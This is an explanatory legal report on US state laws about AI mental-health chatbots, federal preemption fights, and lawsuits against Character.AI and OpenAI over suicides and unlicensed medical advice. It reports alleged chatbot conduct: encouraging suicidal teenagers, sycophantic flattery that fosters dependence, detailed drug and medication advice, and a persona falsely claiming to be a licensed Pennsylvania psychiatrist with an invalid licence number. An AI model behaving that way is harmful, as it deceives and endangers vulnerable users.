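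Advertising the chatbot as a therapist removes most of this doubt. Such advertising does not by itself violate HB 452, and an "AI therapist" can meet the disclosure rule by telling users it is not human. The larger risk is a charge of unlicensed practice, and a company that never considered itself a therapy provider would probably not have filed a policy.

Another Utah law, SB 226, might require disclosure even if HB 452 does not apply. It applies when a consumer asks and in "high-risk" interactions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The National Law Review counts personalised mental health advice as high-risk if the AI also collects sensitive data. However, the high-risk provision seems to be aimed at licensed occupations, so it may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

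Without a claim, the company is probably safe in Nevada. Whether it is safe in Illinois depends on how a court reads "provided to". The advertisement makes the company's position there much worse because it shows that therapy is one of the chatbot's purposes and rules out the exemption for self-help materials.

The three laws also differ if the chatbot tells the user that it is a therapist but the company has not advertised it as one. Nevada would have to show that the company knowingly caused the statement. In Utah, the statement would help show what a reasonable person would believe, whether or not the company knew about it. The Illinois ban does not mention knowledge, so a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's words count as an offer of therapy by the company.

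### The case for a federal framework

A company that operates nationally has to answer such questions state by state. Stanford HAI counts more than 140 state bills on AI in mental health. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists new laws on companion chatbots in Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. An agreement in effect in 43 jurisdictions, including Illinois and Nevada, lets psychologists treat patients across state lines, and Aldhalimi points out that they may also have to follow different AI rules for different patients.

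Aldhalimi proposes a federal *floor* of minimum protections that states could add to. States would still license therapists, while federal agencies would handle consumer protection, medical devices and health data. Requirements would increase with risk, from very few for a mindfulness app to many more for a chatbot that gives therapeutic advice.

A federal floor would help users in states that have no law of their own. It would help companies less, since states could still add different, stricter rules. Only a ceiling, which stops states from exceeding the federal standard, would give companies one set of rules, but it could override stronger state protections.

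Federal law does not guarantee consistency either. Aldhalimi cites the law that requires insurers to cover mental health care on a par with medical care. Federal and state regulators shared its enforcement, and access to care still varied between states. The proposed AI framework would also divide the work among several agencies, so Aldhalimi suggests a central office to coordinate them.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

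*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. The Center for American Progress (2025) explains that a moratorium only pauses the states' authority and need not replace it with a federal standard. At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither for AI, so no federal AI statute overrode the Utah, Nevada or Illinois laws.

The Trump administration tried and failed to add a preemption of state AI laws to two bills in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement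 under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The administration can therefore influence state law without winning a case. It has also pressured Utah Republicans directly, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

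The leading preemption bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that deploy AI. The three 2025 laws would probably survive, because they mainly concern how companies and therapists offer or use AI. Utah's requirements for records and safety reviews come closest to the bill's subject, but companies have to meet them only if they want to use a legal defence. In November Trahan went further and called for a federal minimum standard that would leave more protective state laws in place.

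A separate bill, the KIDS Act, deals with children's use of chatbots. The House passed it by 267 to 117 on 29 June. The version a committee approved in March would require providers to tell children that a chatbot is AI and advise them to take a break after three hours, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the later bipartisan deal would let states set stricter rules. But key senators gave the bill little chance in that form, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

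Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that new AI legislation could also face a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

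## Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI over users' suicides

None of the three 2025 state laws lets a user's family sue under it. Families who blame a chatbot for a death have therefore relied on older law, mainly product liability and negligence. The first of these suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was filed in October 2024, before any of the three laws existed. Most of the details below are allegations from the plaintiffs' complaints, and the companies deny responsibility.

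### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, then found his conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* sets out her account. Setzer started using the service in April 2023, and some of the conversations were sexually explicit. That year he quit a school basketball team, his grades fell and he kept to his room. His family found him a tutor and a therapist. According to screenshots in the complaint, the chatbot asked him whether he had been considering suicide. When he mentioned a fear about dying, it told him this was not a good reason to hold back.

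Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. She also sued Google, which had invested heavily in the company. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices, and she wanted to stop Character.AI from training its models on children's data. Google said that the two companies were unrelated and that it had never helped design or manage Character.AI's model.

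Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. It compared the case to one from the 1980s, in which parents blamed their son's suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims for product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment go ahead. She was not prepared to rule that the chatbot's output, which she called "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model), was protected speech. But she did not rule that it was unprotected, so Character.AI could have raised the defence again later.

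The case ended in a settlement, as The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* reported in May 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Other courts do not have to follow Conway's ruling. Character.AI has since barred children from its chatbots. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and helped bring the case, cites this as evidence that lawsuits change what companies do. That is plausible, but lawmakers and investigators were also pressuring the company by then.

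### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had discussed suicide extensively with ChatGPT before he died. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a maker is responsible for harm from a defective product even if the maker was careful.

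The Raines allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations and chose not to. They say it already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but did not use it for conversations about self-harm. They also say that OpenAI's own system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%.

Other alleged faults concern the way ChatGPT keeps people talking. In a memorandum that accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers in seven later suits list the faults alleged in all eight cases. These include a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, and a tendency to prolong conversations. The lawyers argue that these features make users dependent and can replace their human relationships. All eight cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released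 in May 2024 and retired in February 2026.

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that an order to stop it from discussing self-harm would violate the First Amendment.

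The two sides' figures are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still continue a conversation that the company's own system has flagged as dangerous. OpenAI can cite the referrals as proof that its safeguards worked, and the Raines can reply that each referral shows the software had detected a risk and continued the conversation anyway.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' case with 11 other suits in a single proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 suits until a new judge took over. Until then, he also barred further dispute over whether the complaints were legally sound. Conway had ruled on that question about Garcia's complaint.

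The proceeding has kept growing. Lanier Law Firm counted 19 suits in an undated announcement, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026) expected three more to join. The Raine case seems to have had no trial or ruling on liability by December 2026.

### Suits over adults

Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, the groups behind Garcia's case, filed seven suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Four are over deaths, including those of Zane Shamblin, 23, and Amaurie Lacey, 17, the only minor in the seven cases. In the other three, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave them delusions and, in two cases, suicidal thoughts.

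Cases about adults are harder for the plaintiffs in one respect. Garcia and the Raines can argue that a child should never have been able to have such conversations, and a company could prevent them with age checks or parental controls. The widow of Joe Ceccanti, who was 48, has to argue that OpenAI's design made ChatGPT too dangerous for adults, or that OpenAI should have warned them.

MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) lists assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter among the claims in the November suits. Although these are names of crimes, the suits are civil and cannot send anyone to prison. In the four suits over deaths, the families allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately helping or encouraging someone to die by suicide. They rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can count as a breach of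 the duty of care. The requirement that the help or encouragement be deliberate is an obstacle, because software has no intentions in the legal sense and it would be very hard to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to die.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, which is why OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell University, told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that these cases are "on the line between speech and a product". Consumer protection law generally does not apply to books, for instance, but a company that makes blenders has to ensure they are safe.

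Conway let Garcia's product liability claim go ahead, so she must have accepted, at least at that early stage, that Character.AI's app could be a product. Plaintiffs can also point to *KGM v. Meta*, a suit over social media addiction. A jury in that case awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, according to Lanier Law Firm, whose managing attorney co-led the trial team. The verdict suggests that juries will hold companies responsible for how they design an online service, but other people's posts in a feed are quite different from text that a company's own model composes.

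OpenAI could win this argument and still lose the case, because negligence law covers services too. The families would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Their allegation that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early is therefore important. They say it did so despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily.

### Free speech and Section 230

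Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks OpenAI's defences have merit. He told the New York Times that people at every chatbot company decide what their system will output, much as publishers decide what to publish, and that the Constitution protects those choices as speech.

The comparison is weaker for generative AI than for a book, because nobody at the company wrote or read the reply that a particular user received. OpenAI's free speech argument is strongest against the Raines' demand that ChatGPT not discuss self-harm at all, because that demand is about content. A complaint that ChatGPT had no way to end a dangerous conversation is mostly about design. A broad ban on discussing self-harm could also stop ChatGPT from talking to people who want help.

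Courts were still hearing this argument late in 2026. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a federal case in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. Neither OpenAI nor its critics have an appeal court ruling to rely on.

Garcia also argued that Section 230 did not apply to Character.AI, and Conway's ruling did not settle the point. Section 230 is a weak defence for OpenAI because it covers only content supplied by others. Character.AI has a somewhat better argument because its users create most of the characters, and a user might write the description that makes a character cruel or seductive. But the company's model writes everything the character says, and the families object mainly to those replies.

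### Defects, warnings and misuse

Plaintiffs must also show that the chatbot's design or warnings were defective.

A warning can help a company avoid liability. ABA Journal mentions a defamation suit by a radio host about whom ChatGPT had made false statements. OpenAI was not liable, partly because it had told users that the output was sometimes wrong. But a notice about accuracy does not warn lonely users that they may become dependent on the chatbot, or parents that it may discuss suicide with their child. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care is more relevant, but the families can reply that the company designed ChatGPT to sound like a caring friend, and that users will trust what it says over a disclaimer.

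James Gatto, a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, told ABA Journal that the result may depend on whether there were safeguards and whether the problem was "a user issue". OpenAI raised the second point, user misuse, as a defence against the Raines. This defence usually fails if the maker could have foreseen the misuse, and OpenAI clearly foresaw that some users would write about self-harm, because it had a system that looked for such messages. The defence is more promising if a user deliberately got around the safeguards, though a court might still ask whether they were too easy for a distressed teenager to evade.

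OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o and says it has improved ChatGPT's safeguards. This does not affect the families' claims for damages, which concern the version their relatives used, but it could weaken their requests for court orders, because a judge may see little reason to order changes that a company has already made.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Causation is probably the hardest part of these cases. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. Plaintiffs have to persuade the court that the death was foreseeable and that the chatbot contributed to it. Goldman doubts they can, because he thinks it is usually impossible to trace a suicide back to a single cause.

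Eliot is right that suicide rarely has one cause, but to prove causation in California, a plaintiff generally has to show only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if illness or family trouble was another. The families also have a written record of the person's conversations with the chatbot, often covering months, which most suicide cases lack. But the record doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

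Prior illness matters for the same reason. OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts to argue that he was already at risk. Other plaintiffs try to rule out prior illness as a cause. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family sued in October 2026, had no history of mental health problems, and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the complaint in Shamblin's case alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his suicide.

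*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. His illness makes it harder to say how much of the harm ChatGPT caused, but easier to argue that OpenAI should have planned for users like him, because a company that knows many of its users are mentally ill can hardly call harm to them unforeseeable.

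Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two suits concern his conversations with ChatGPT. One, in a California state court, is over whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and the other, brought by his estate in federal court, is over whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal suit in favour of the state one because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

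Eliot's 2023 podcast episode on proximate cause came out before Setzer's death, so it cannot be a comment on any of these suits.

### Claims of practising medicine without a licence

In May 2026, Leila Turner-Scott and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI over the death of her son, Sam Nelson, a student who died in May 2025 after taking drugs. His death was not a suicide. The family says ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs and told him to see a medical professional, but over time began to give him detailed advice. Their suit alleges wrongful death and the unauthorised practice of medicine. The second claim brings the licensing rules behind the state bans into the lawsuits.

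The second claim concerns what ChatGPT told Nelson rather than whether OpenAI designed it defectively. It treats the advice as if it came from a person acting as his doctor without a licence. To win damages for his death, the Scotts would still have to prove that the advice caused it. OpenAI can also answer that it gives the public information, as a medical website does, and has no patients.

The Scotts want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, where users can upload medical records to get personalised advice. Jain told them that about 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. A ruling that answering such questions is practising medicine would affect OpenAI far more than a damages award to one family.

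Others have since made similar claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a suit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

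### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

A state can enforce its licensing law without having to prove that a chatbot caused harm. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 under the state's Medical Practice Act, which lets a court stop the unlicensed practice of medicine without proof that anyone was hurt.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator gathered the state's evidence by opening a free account on Character.AI and searching for "psychiatry", which brought up many characters. He chose one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April 2026.

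The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him for medication, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be registered as a psychiatrist in the UK. He then asked whether she had a licence in Pennsylvania. She said yes and gave a number that was not a valid medical licence number there.

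Pennsylvania alleges that Character.AI practises medicine unlawfully by *allowing* a character to present itself as a licensed doctor. This goes further than Nevada's rule on claims, which would require the state to show that the company knowingly caused or programmed the claim. Character.AI could reply that its characters are fictional and that a user who picks one from a list knows this. That defence is reasonable for a chatbot that plays a pirate, but much weaker for one that gives a real state's name and a licence number to someone who has just described symptoms of depression.

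White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA also found chatbots on five services besides Character.AI, including Replika and Talkie, that gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. On some services, the reporter first had to write a description to create a chatbot doctor. Those results are less damning because the reporter had asked for the role, but a user in distress might do the same and believe the answer.

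### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have brought similar suits against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The suits cite suicides and dangerous medical advice as examples of the harm, and also include complaints about children's data and poor tax advice.

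A state that sues OpenAI over misleading claims of safety has to show that what the company told the public was misleading, but it probably does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, but nine state courts will consider much the same accusations separately and could reach different conclusions.
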